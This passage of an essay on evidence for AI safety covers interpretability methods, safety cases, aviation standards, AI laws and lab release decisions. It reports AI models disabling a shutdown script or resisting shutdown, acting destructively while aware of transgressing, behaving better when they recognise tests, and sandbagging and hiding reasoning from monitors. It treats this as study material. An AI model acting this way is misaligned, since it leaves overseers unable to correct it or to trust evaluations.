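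Some of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical reason. It tried the rules for a goal in the order people had entered them, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because someone had typed that rule first. The order of conditions within a rule sometimes did have a reason, but nobody had written it down. If a rule checks the patient's age before checking for alcoholism, the program never asks whether a toddler is an alcoholic, yet no rule states that toddlers aren't alcoholics. The ratings were also ambiguous, because a number such as 0.8 could combine how likely a disease was with how important it was to consider when choosing a treatment.

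Clancey at first thought of the missing justifications as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. By the time of *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he saw them as records of why designers had preferred one version of a rule to another, and he thought people could produce any number of them for or against the same rule. He also wrote that he should have given students the program and challenged them to find patients it got wrong. That behavioural test would have provided evidence about safety that the explanations lacked. A doctor can read Rule 37 and object to it, which is a real advantage over a network, but MYCIN's account of using the rule is not evidence that the rule is right.

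### Hidden units that stand for something

Connectionists couldn't offer a list of rules, but they argued that a network's hidden units could come to represent meaningful properties without anyone specifying them. The best early demonstration is Hinton (1986), *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, which uses two 12-person families, one English and one Italian, with identical family trees.

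The network had to complete statements such as "Colin has aunt …". Each person and each of 12 relationships had its own input unit, so nothing in the input suggested that Colin was English or young. The 24 person units fed into just six hidden units, so the network could not keep a separate unit for each person. The two trees contain 104 facts. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them with backpropagation, in 1,500 passes, and tested it on the other four. It got all four right in one run and three in another.

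Hinton then looked at the weights into the six hidden units. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. A second encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. None encoded a person's sex, which puzzled him at first. This is probably because the relationship already determines the sex of the person in the answer, since an aunt is always a woman.

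The weights in Hinton's network were readable partly because he shrank each one by 0.2 per cent after every change, so a weight stayed large only if it kept reducing the error. The network would have learned the facts without this shrinking, in 573 passes. It also had only 576 connections between its units, few enough to show in a diagram. Hinton's evidence that he had read the units correctly was that the pattern made sense and that the network did well on four unseen facts. This is reasonable evidence for a small network in a field everybody understands, but when a network has learned something unfamiliar, an explanation that makes sense to the reader may still be wrong.

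### Extracting rules from networks

In the 1990s researchers tried to extract rules from trained networks. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) said it was becoming clear that networks might never realise their full potential without some form of explanation. Towell and Shavlik thought it was extremely difficult to extract rules from an arbitrary network, so they built a network from rules, trained it and then extracted the revised rules. Thrun passed ranges of unit activity through the layers, much as verification tools now do, to extract if-then rules.

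The program TREPAN took another route and ignored the weights. As Craven and Shavlik describe in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, it asks the network to classify thousands of examples, many of them invented for the purpose, and grows a decision tree that gives the same answers. Each branch applies a test such as "at least two of these three conditions hold". They limited the trees to 15 branching points so that people could read them. Fidelity is the share of test cases on which the tree and the network agree:

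| Task | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of TREPAN's tree | Accuracy of an ordinary decision tree | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than trees learned straight from the data, and its tree for protein-coding DNA had 10 branching points instead of 155. A hospital might well use the heart-disease tree instead of the network. But if it kept the network and showed patients the tree as an explanation, the explanation would be wrong for about 18 of the 303 people in the data, and a doctor reading the tree could not tell which ones. The tree and the network may also reach the same prediction for different reasons.

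Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, pointed out that researchers were pursuing two conflicting goals, accuracy and fidelity to the network. If a network misdiagnoses a patient, the extracted rules can get that case right only by departing from what the network does. Zhou proposed separating rule extraction *using* networks, where the aim is a good readable classifier and fidelity doesn't matter, from rule extraction *for* networks, where the aim is to understand the network and accuracy doesn't matter. A safety assessor who has to approve the network itself needs fidelity, because rules that corrected the network's mistakes would hide them.

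### Features, probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability pursue Zhou's second goal with much larger networks. When a language model processes a word, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers search these for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". A few of Hinton's units represented one feature each, but a unit in a large network often responds to several unrelated things.

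One explanation is that a network can represent more features than it has units. For example, two units can represent three features as arrows of length 1 in a plane, spaced 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, measuring along its arrow gives 1, while measuring along either of the others gives cos 120° = −0.5, which a threshold at zero removes. If the first two are present together, each measures 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the readings are less clear. The arrangement works well as long as the features seldom occur together, but neither unit represents a single feature.

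A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to recover such features. It converts an activation list x into a much longer list f, most of whose entries should be zero, and then tries to rebuild x from f. If x̂ is the rebuilt version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Nothing in the formula rewards features that people can understand. Researchers hope the features will be understandable, and label each one by looking at the texts that activate it most.

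When researchers already know which property they want, they can train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input and predicts the property. Suppose a probe on the bank's loan network predicts an applicant's sex with 90 per cent accuracy. That proves the activations contain the information, but the network may never use it to decide about loans. Some early probes seemed to extract more from random activations than from those of a trained network, which suggests that the probes were learning to predict the property themselves rather than revealing what the network had learned. To show that the network uses a property, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

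### An activation-patching calculation

Activation patching is a standard way to do this. Suppose the bank now uses a language model that reads a loan file and answers "risky" or "safe". The model's score is its output for "risky" minus its output for "safe", so a positive score means it flags the loan. The score is 3 for the clean file, in which the applicant missed four payments, and −1 for the corrupted file, in which the applicant missed none.

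The researcher runs the model on the corrupted file again, but replaces the activations of one component with the values they had on the clean file. Everything after that component runs as usual. If the score is now 2, the share of the difference that the patch restores is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4,

or 75 per cent. This establishes a cause. The two runs are identical apart from the patch, so the patch must have raised the score, and by enough to turn a "safe" answer into a "risky" one. A probe could not have shown this.

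Percentages measured by patching one component at a time need not add up to 100, so the 75 per cent figure is not the component's share of the computation. Suppose two components each detect missed payments and the model uses whichever signal is larger. Patching either one alone would restore 100 per cent, and the two figures would add up to 200. If the model instead needs both signals, patching either one alone would restore nothing, and a researcher who tested components one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was involved.

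It also doesn't show that the model needs the component. To test that, the researcher has to patch in the other direction, putting the corrupted activations into the clean run. If the score falls only from 3 to 2.5, the model has lost 0.5/4, or 12.5 per cent, of the difference, because other parts can do the same job. An engineer who removed the component to stop the model using missed payments would then see little change.

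The test also does not establish what the component detects. The two files differ in the number of missed payments, but one also contains a word the other lacks, and the component might respond to that word instead, so the researcher has to repeat the test with other wordings and applicants. Even complete results would concern how the model reaches its answers, and the bank would still need other evidence about how often those answers are wrong.

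Researchers use such interventions to find circuits, groups of components that together perform a task. One well-known circuit continues repeated patterns. When the input is "ABABA", one attention head (a component that selects which earlier words to draw on) locates an earlier "A", and another finds what came after it, so the model predicts "B".

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Not all research labelled "mechanistic" meets the causal standard. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four uses of the word. The strictest covers only research that explains a network through the internal causes of its output. A looser use covers any study of activations or weights, including probing. The word can also refer to work by one particular research community, whatever its methods, or to all interpretability research.

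Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, when he was at OpenAI and most interpretability research was about images. He wanted to distinguish his study of circuits from popular methods that highlight important pixels, which researchers were starting to doubt. His colleagues later compared the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. That goal owes something to symbolic AI, because the ideal result would be a program that a person could have written.

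When this group turned to language models in 2021, computational linguists were already studying the models' internals. They had used probes, analyzed attention patterns and examined single neurons, and had held a workshop on the subject since 2018. Many of the newcomers came from outside the field and worried that AI might threaten human survival. They published on blogs and forums, and some argued against publishing more widely in case it sped up dangerous AI. Neither side read much of the other's work. One linguistics researcher joked that people regularly reinvented probing. A popular guide credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

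Linguists then began to call their own work "mechanistic", partly because students and funders liked the label. Saphra and Wiegreffe welcome the energy and money that the newer community brought, and want the two groups to work together. The loose usage is a problem for anyone who assesses safety, because a developer can truthfully call an analysis mechanistic when it shows only a correlation.

### Google DeepMind gives up on full reverse-engineering

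Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations with a given number of active features. The team's designs improved on this measure. A perfect score would have been a major success, but the researchers could infer little from a partial improvement about what the features were useful for.

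The team learned more by trying to use the features that sparse autoencoders found. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. The features also worked poorly when researchers used them to make a model forget things. Sparse autoencoders did help to discover things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs that a model represents whether it knows about a person or place. The team concluded that the method was useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into it.

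In December 2025 the team announced a wider change. It would stop aiming for a nearly complete account of how a network works and adopt what it called pragmatic interpretability. Researchers would start from a goal that matters for safety and choose a proxy task, which is a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for that goal. They would then try the simplest methods first, even if these didn't involve the model's internals.

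In one of the team's examples, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned it that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after they had asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. When they added a sentence saying that shutdown took absolute priority, it complied every time, and they ended the investigation there. The experiment has the same logic as patching, but it changes a sentence in the prompt instead of an activation. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the extra sentence.

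Defenders of more ambitious research objected that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity. They argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be used for, and would have achieved less under the roughly two-week limit on exploration that the team recommends. One critic saw the change as part of a longer decline, in which deep learning put the early aim of understanding thought on hold in favour of results that were easier to measure. The critic admitted that it was easy to fit such a story to the past. DARPA's speech tests came long before deep learning's success, which suggests that the emphasis on measurable results came first.

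The team accepted part of the objection, agreeing that the greatest discoveries might come from undirected work, though its members disagreed about how much of it to do. But the team thought researchers were already too drawn to such work, and it did not object to complicated methods that were shown to work on a task. Others replied to the critic that most progress comes from modest steps anyway. One long-standing sceptic, by contrast, complained that the failure had been foreseeable for years.

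The defenders are right that two years of disappointing results with one method cannot show that full understanding is impossible, but the team didn't claim they could. Its strongest point is about how researchers would know they were succeeding. If they believe a circuit explains some behaviour, they should be able to predict what will happen when someone changes the circuit, and the team counts a successful prediction of this kind as a proxy task. Researchers motivated by curiosity can still meet this requirement. An explanation that yields no predictions is like the justifications that Clancey's doctors made up on request.

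### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's leading example came from a rival company. In 2025 Anthropic ran its usual tests for harmful behaviour on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of such behaviour fell to zero. But the model had also become much better at recognising that it was being tested, so the result might have reflected the test conditions more than how the model would otherwise behave.

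Anthropic's researchers responded by changing its activations. A common way to find the direction in the activations that corresponds to a concept is to average them over texts that involve it, and then subtract the average over similar texts that don't. If v is such a direction for "this is a test", the researchers can replace each activation list x with

x − αv,

where α sets the strength of the change. This is called steering. With the sense of being tested partly suppressed in this way, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in about 8 per cent of the tests.

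In terms of the bank's chatbot, the researchers were trying to reduce a, the share of conversations it recognises as tests, towards zero to see how it behaves when it does not recognise a test. The result is good evidence that the original zero was unreliable.

It is weaker evidence that 8 per cent is the true rate. The direction v may include more than the idea of a test. If it also includes something related to good behaviour, subtracting it would make the model behave worse whether or not the model had recognised a test. The DeepMind researchers doubted that this had happened, but thought it was important to check. A useful control is to subtract unrelated directions of the same strength and see how much the behaviour changes. The tests are also artificial, so even a perfect correction would give the rate only for unusual situations that testers had invented. Sparse autoencoders did no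 better at this than the simple direction.

### What the 2026 system cards add

Developers publish a system card, a report on tests and risks, with most major models. In 2026 Anthropic made inspection of internals a regular part of its cards, and the card for Claude Mythos Preview has a separate section on it. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". To find the features that affected an answer, Anthropic calculated how much a slight change in each would alter the output, a quick approximation to patching each one separately. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic also looked for signs that the model recognised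 a test without saying so, and examined whether suppressing that recognition changed its behaviour. The later card for Claude Opus 4.7 presents much the same analysis as routine.

A June finding about Mythos 5 shows what inspection can add to a transcript. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wanted. According to Anthropic, its internals indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. A transcript can show that a model deleted files, but often not whether it misunderstood its instructions. This matters because clearer instructions may fix a misunderstanding but will do less to stop a model from breaking rules it understands. The finding depends, however, on the model's internal features being labelled correctly. A feature labelled as wrongdoing could also be active when a model is merely reading about someone else's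 wrongdoing.

By November Anthropic was reporting internal findings as scores. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the behavioural audit, and a judge rated the transcript from 1 to 10 for the model's recognition that it was being tested. A rating of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence linked this recognition to a particular choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts were rated 6 or more, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

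In the article, cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how recognising a test changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction. That gap affects the bank's calculation. If the chatbot recognised a test in 43 per cent of the bank's 3,000 clean conversations and behaved perfectly because of it, the upper bound on the leak rate would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 570, which the bank could probably accept. But that assumes the judge caught every case. If it missed half, the true share would be 86 per cent and the bound would be about 1 in 140. And if recognising a test sometimes makes the model behave worse, the audit may overstate the danger. Steering experiments like the one on Sonnet 4.5 could help separate these possibilities, and publishing their results beside the 43 per cent would make that number much more useful.

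### Interpretability as a scored task

Judging interpretability methods by proxy tasks applies the benchmark standard to them, at least partly. Researchers fix a task, compare methods by score and drop an elegant method if a crude one does better, as DARPA did with speech recognisers. The reason is similar too, since specialists had found it easy to fool themselves about their progress and a score was a check on their judgement.

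The DeepMind team treats its tasks as disposable, and researchers are supposed to replace a task when it stops tracking the real goal. The team warns, for example, that a lie detector could do very well by catching models that write "I should lie now" and be useless against a model that lies without writing it. Replacing tasks is easier for one team than for a whole field, where people need a stable task to compare their results and soon begin to compete on it.

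A task can also test how well researchers understand a model. Sam Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked researchers who had not been told the goal to find it. The organisers knew the answer, so they could score the attempts. Even this task had a shortcut, because the material given to the researchers included the training documents that planted the goal, and some solutions amounted to a clever text search.

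Such scores could support a kind of safety claim that behavioural tests handle badly, the claim that a model has no hidden goal. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has one. An inspection method finds 9 out of 10 planted goals and never raises a false alarm, and it finds nothing in this model. The chance that the model has a hidden goal is now

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1 per cent.

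If the method finds only half of the goals that arise by accident in ordinary training, the answer is 5.3 per cent. Nobody can measure that second detection rate directly, because there is no independent record of which goals arose by accident. The assessor would have to argue that accidental goals leave the same kinds of traces in the activations as planted ones. That argument depends on how well researchers understand how networks represent goals, which the more ambitious research was meant to explain.

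## What regulators, assessors and laboratories accept

Assessors have to decide whether to approve systems before researchers learn how networks represent goals. They work from standards, laws and company policies that set out what evidence is enough. In aviation, engineers must test their software but may use proofs in place of some tests. The rules for the most capable AI models depend mainly on behavioural tests. Three American states require developers to publish how they assess risk but don't prescribe a method.

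### Aircraft software

Regulators in Europe and the United States accept DO-178C, a standard from 2011, as a way to show that aircraft software is fit for use. It has five levels, based on the worst that could happen if the software failed. The developer must meet 71 objectives at level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, and none at level E, where a failure wouldn't affect safety.

Most of the objectives concern how engineers write and check the program. They must be able to trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and all the code back to a requirement. They derive tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercised. At level A they also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Under the bank's rule, for example, a loan is risky if the applicant missed more than two payments and has debts above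 40 per cent of income. Three test applicants are enough: one who meets both conditions, one with only the missed payments and one with only the debts. The program should flag only the first, and comparing that result with the other two shows that each condition can change the outcome. A decision with ten conditions needs as few as 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

None of this yields a failure rate. Butler and Finelli had shown that nobody could measure one as low as aircraft require, and under DO-178C, reaching a level does not assign a failure rate to the software. Regulators accept disciplined development instead. This approach has a good record, but it depends on the requirements being right. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after software pushed their noses down, killing 346 people. The software largely did what its requirements said,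 but they let it act on a single faulty sensor.

The DO-333 supplement lets engineers use formal proof in place of some reviews and tests. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false, and the engineers must justify every assumption. They still have to run some tests on the real computer because, as Fetzer argued, a proof covers only a model of the machine. Airbus had already replaced some tests of small program units with proofs on the A380. Proof is optional under DO-333, so a manufacturer will use it where it costs less than testing.

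### Why trained networks fit the standard badly

Suppose an aircraft maker wants a network to find the runway in a camera picture. The network's code is a few loops of multiplication and addition, plus an activation function with two branches. A single picture may run every line and take both branches, which would give the tester complete coverage of the code but almost no information about the weights. The engineers can't trace a weight back to a requirement. They also can't write the main requirement in full, because nobody has a formula for what a runway looks like, so the training pictures become part of the specification.

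The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore written separate guidance for machine learning. The second issue, from March 2024, covers only systems that assist people or work alongside them and that stop learning before they enter service. EASA asks for "learning assurance" in place of the trace from requirement to code. The developer defines the conditions in which the system will work, such as altitude, light and weather, and shows that the data cover them. The developer then measures performance on separate test data and checks that small changes to the input don't cause large changes in the output. For the sensor device, the developer would have had to state that readings normally fall between 0 and 6 before choosing the test readings, which would have exposed the network's weakness.

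EASA also asks for explanations, both for the engineers who develop a system and for the people who use it. This requirement is broader than mechanistic interpretability, because a pilot may only need to see which part of the picture the system took for the runway. EASA accepts formal methods as one way to produce some of the evidence. In 2023 EASA and Collins Aerospace, an equipment maker, published a study of how these methods could check a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

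Standards for other machines take a similar approach. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, calls for an argument that the AI is safe enough, with evidence for each part. The University of York's 2021 method for machine learning in autonomous systems, AMLAS, lets developers verify a model by testing, formal verification or both. Both require the developer to explain why the chosen evidence supports the claim, which is the purpose of a safety case.

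### A fragment of a safety case

Safety cases spread in Britain after major accidents. An explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, and the government then made offshore operators argue in writing that their installations were safe, instead of only showing that they had followed rules. The bank could do the same for its chatbot. One fragment might read:

- Claim: the chatbot reveals another customer's balance in fewer than one in a million conversations.
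- Argument: the chatbot can get a balance only from the access control, which never returns anyone else's.
- Evidence: a machine-checked proof of the access control, and a log of 30 million lookups that all matched the logged-in customer.
- Doubt: the bank trained the chatbot on transcripts of old conversations, so it may have memorised some balances.

The proof covers every pair of account numbers, provided nothing interferes with the program while it runs. The log is behavioural evidence about that assumption. By the 3/n rule, 30 million clean lookups put the rate of interference below about one in ten million, which is well within the claim.

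The doubt leaves all of this evidence intact and still defeats the argument. A chatbot that repeats a memorised balance never calls the access control, so the proof has no bearing on it. Safety engineers call a doubt of this kind a defeater. If the bank's only evidence about memorised balances is 3,000 clean conversations, that route could leak once in a thousand conversations. The chance of a leak by either route is at most the sum of the two:

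0.0000001 + 0.001 ≈ 0.001.

The bank's evidence therefore supports a claim a thousand times weaker than the one the bank made. A longer proof or log for the access control would not change that.

Researchers might inspect the chatbot's activations for signs that it recognises old account numbers. Such signs would confirm the doubt, but a search that found none would help much less, because nobody knows how often it misses them. The bank would do better to retrain the chatbot on transcripts with the balances removed. An assessor could then check the training files with an ordinary program, and the argument would not depend on understanding the network.

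Everyone involved can also sign off on a bad safety case. A British Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found serious errors in the safety case and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than thirty years. People trying to show that a system is safe tend to stop looking for defeaters, so a safety case needs a reader whose job is to find them.

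### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), part of a voluntary code of practice, explains how to meet them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) notes that a company may show compliance in other ways, and that the Commission can enforce the Act's rules from 2 August 2026, for example by demanding access to a model or recalling it.

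A company that signs the code has to run model evaluations throughout a model's life. The examples are all behavioural: benchmarks, attempts by testers to provoke bad behaviour, and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. The law firm Kennedys says the company must also be able to show why the remaining risks are acceptable, run lighter evaluations at set points, and reassess its safety framework at least once a year. It has to state the foreseeable conditions in which its justification would no longer hold. These conditions are defeaters, and the bank would have had to consider its old transcripts to list them.

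The code permits proof but does not require it. Its list of possible safeguards includes techniques that give strong quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, the kind that advocates of guaranteed safe AI want to develop.

Inspection of internals is also optional, though this could change without an amendment. Signatories accept that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk. If most leading developers began inspecting their models' internals before release, the Commission could reasonably ask why another had not. Under the same wording, a company does not have to produce a proof about a large model, since nobody can yet do so.

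### Three state laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, places four main duties on the developers it covers, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). They must publish a framework for managing risk, publish a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office and report critical safety incidents. According to CalMatters' digest of the bill, the framework must describe how the developer takes account of national and international standards. The law doesn't say which evidence a developer needs before it releases a model. An analysis for a California Assembly committee called this "a very light-touch approach" and contrasted it with a much broader bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

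New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a developer would have needed evidence that its model was safe enough to release. The amended act mainly requires developers to publish an account of how they decide whether a model is safe enough. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the amended act as one of three laws built on the same template, with California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315.

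Illinois has added a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year to examine their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and Latham & Watkins (2026) date the audit requirement from 1 January 2028. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises rules on what auditors may see and what the developer must publish afterwards. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a move from disclosure to verification.

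An auditor verifies compliance, but a developer can comply with a weak framework. If the bank's framework promised 300 test conversations, an auditor would confirm that the bank had held 300. That finding would be accurate, but the leak rate could still be one in a hundred. The auditor would catch a bank that had promised 3,000 conversations and held 300, which matters because nobody outside the bank could otherwise tell.

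### Tests and disclosure

When a rule requires tests, the regulator can judge the results. A disclosure rule instead gives the public a description to judge. Suppose one law required banks to test every chatbot for leaks with the best available methods, and another required them to publish how they check for leaks. A bank that wrote "our staff tried it for an afternoon" would break the first law but might satisfy the second.

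Disclosure still has some force. In California, a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and the state can fine it if it doesn't, so a promise to run a test becomes a legal duty. But vague promises are easier to keep, so a developer that commits to a maximum failure rate takes on a legal risk that a competitor avoids by promising "appropriate evaluations".

Legislators also had a reason not to specify a test method. Tests of AI models stop being informative within a year or two, so a law that named one would soon force developers to report a score that meant little. The EU still requires testing and avoids this problem by referring to the state of the art, but this leaves companies less certain about what will satisfy the regulator.

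Three proposals in the US Congress would go further than the state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news outlet Transformer in December 2026, reports that all three, including Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. If release required approval, an official rather than the company would decide what evidence is enough, but the official would still have to choose among the same imperfect kinds of evidence.

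### Anthropic's release of Fable 5.2

The companies currently make that decision themselves. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company can offer Fable to everyone because it has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and organisations must apply to use it. The general release therefore depended on the safeguards working, and the evidence that they work is behavioural. The same was true of Fable 5's release in June. Its safeguards sent questions on some topics to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the company set them cautiously, so they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average.

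Anthropic also had to decide whether the model had crossed the second of its danger thresholds for biology. Teams of experts worked with it for up to 16 hours on difficult research problems. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without it, compared with 8.4 days for reports produced with an earlier model. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, agrees with the decision but criticizes how the company reached it: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." Mowshowitz wants to know what score would have changed the answer. A threshold needs such a figure, though DARPA's contests did not. If nobody sets it before the test, the company can explain afterwards why any result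 fell short.

Safeguards against misuse don't address the risk that the model itself might pursue harmful ends, so that risk needs a different argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August about earlier models, sets out this argument in eight numbered claims, much as a safety case would. Claim 3 is that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Four lines of argument support it: experience with still earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how the company trained the models the report covers, and an assessment of those models.

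Anthropic rates some of these lines of evidence as showing only that the problem is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and combines them into "very unlikely". Whether the combined rating is justified depends on how independent the lines are, as with Butler and Finelli's redundant programs. If each of three lines had a one-in-five chance of missing the problem, and they failed independently, the chance of all three missing it would be below 1 per cent. If they always failed together, for the same reason, the figure would stay at 20 per cent. Evaluation awareness could be such a shared cause, since earlier models may also have behaved well because they recognised the tests. Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the report's limitations, along with hidden capabilities and sudden changes as models grow.

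Inspection is part of the assessment of the models. Anthropic's card for the 5.2 models covers it in a section of the alignment chapter, so the findings count towards one line of argument among several. They can raise or lower confidence in the behavioural results, but they could not have been the sole basis for the decision.

### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 after concluding that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company could no longer argue that the model was incapable of serious harm, so it relied on evidence that the model would refuse harmful requests, that other safeguards would stop what it didn't refuse, and that monitors would detect anything the safeguards missed. At first, OpenAI gave only a group of testers access to the most advanced cyber capabilities.

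Most of the evidence in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was harder to trick into helping attackers and safer with difficult requests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often. These comparisons show that Astra is an improvement, but not that it is safe enough, because half of an unacceptable rate may still be unacceptable, and a more capable model can do more damage each time it misbehaves. The overview doesn't mention a formal proof or an inspection of activations.

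OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is frank about the limits of the tests. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It also explained that its standard questions come from cases that earlier models had handled badly, so the error rates don't describe ordinary use. One test of attacks over several turns is suitably strict, since the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of the attacker's attempts.

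Monitoring provided weaker evidence of safety than before. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating thoughts in it. When testers told the model to underperform, the monitors didn't catch it. This also matters for capability tests, which developers use to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, because a model that can hide an ability could be judged to be below it. OpenAI's defence is that these results came from tests in which it pushed the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall. The lower rate of violations is reasonable evidence of how the model tends to behave, though it comes from behavioural tests with the same weakness.

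By November the company was relying on this kind of evidence for a still more capable model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cyberattacks and High for biology and chemistry. OpenAI also rated it High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, which was a first for a model it had released to customers. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising them. Mowshowitz considers equal scores a decline because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. His view is reasonable, since the same score is weaker evidence if the model recognises more of the tests, but the scores alone can't show whether the model's behaviour in use has changed.

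### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind comes closest to making the safety case a formal step. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's own reviewers must approve a safety case for any model that reaches a critical capability level before the model's general release. The framework requires an argument but lets the developers decide which evidence belongs in it.

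Gemini 3 Pro, which the company released in November 2025, didn't need one for that reason. Google DeepMind tested it in areas including cyberattacks, biology and manipulation, and concluded that it had reached none of the critical levels. Capability tests were therefore enough to support that decision, as they no longer were for OpenAI with cyberattacks.

### The documents compared

In the table, "permits" means a developer may use the evidence to meet the rule, and "leaves open" means the rule gives the evidence no particular role.

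| Document or decision | Proof | Inspection of internals | Behavioural tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-333, aircraft software | Permits, in place of some tests and reviews | Requires reviews of code, traced to requirements | Requires |
| EASA guidance on machine learning, 2024 | Permits | Asks for explanations suited to the user | Asks for tests on separate data |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Permits | Permits | Requires of signatories |
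| California SB 53 | Leaves open | Leaves open | Requires disclosure of the developer's methods |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Leaves open | Leaves open | Requires disclosure of the developer's methods |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Leaves open | Leaves open | Requires disclosure, and an audit of compliance |
| Federal bills, proposed | Not settled | Not settled | Would set up evaluations |
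| Anthropic, Fable 5.2 | No part in the decision | Supporting evidence | Main evidence, with safeguards |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | No part in the decision | No stated part, apart from reading written reasoning | Main evidence, with safeguards and monitoring |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | No part in the decision | No stated part | Main evidence |

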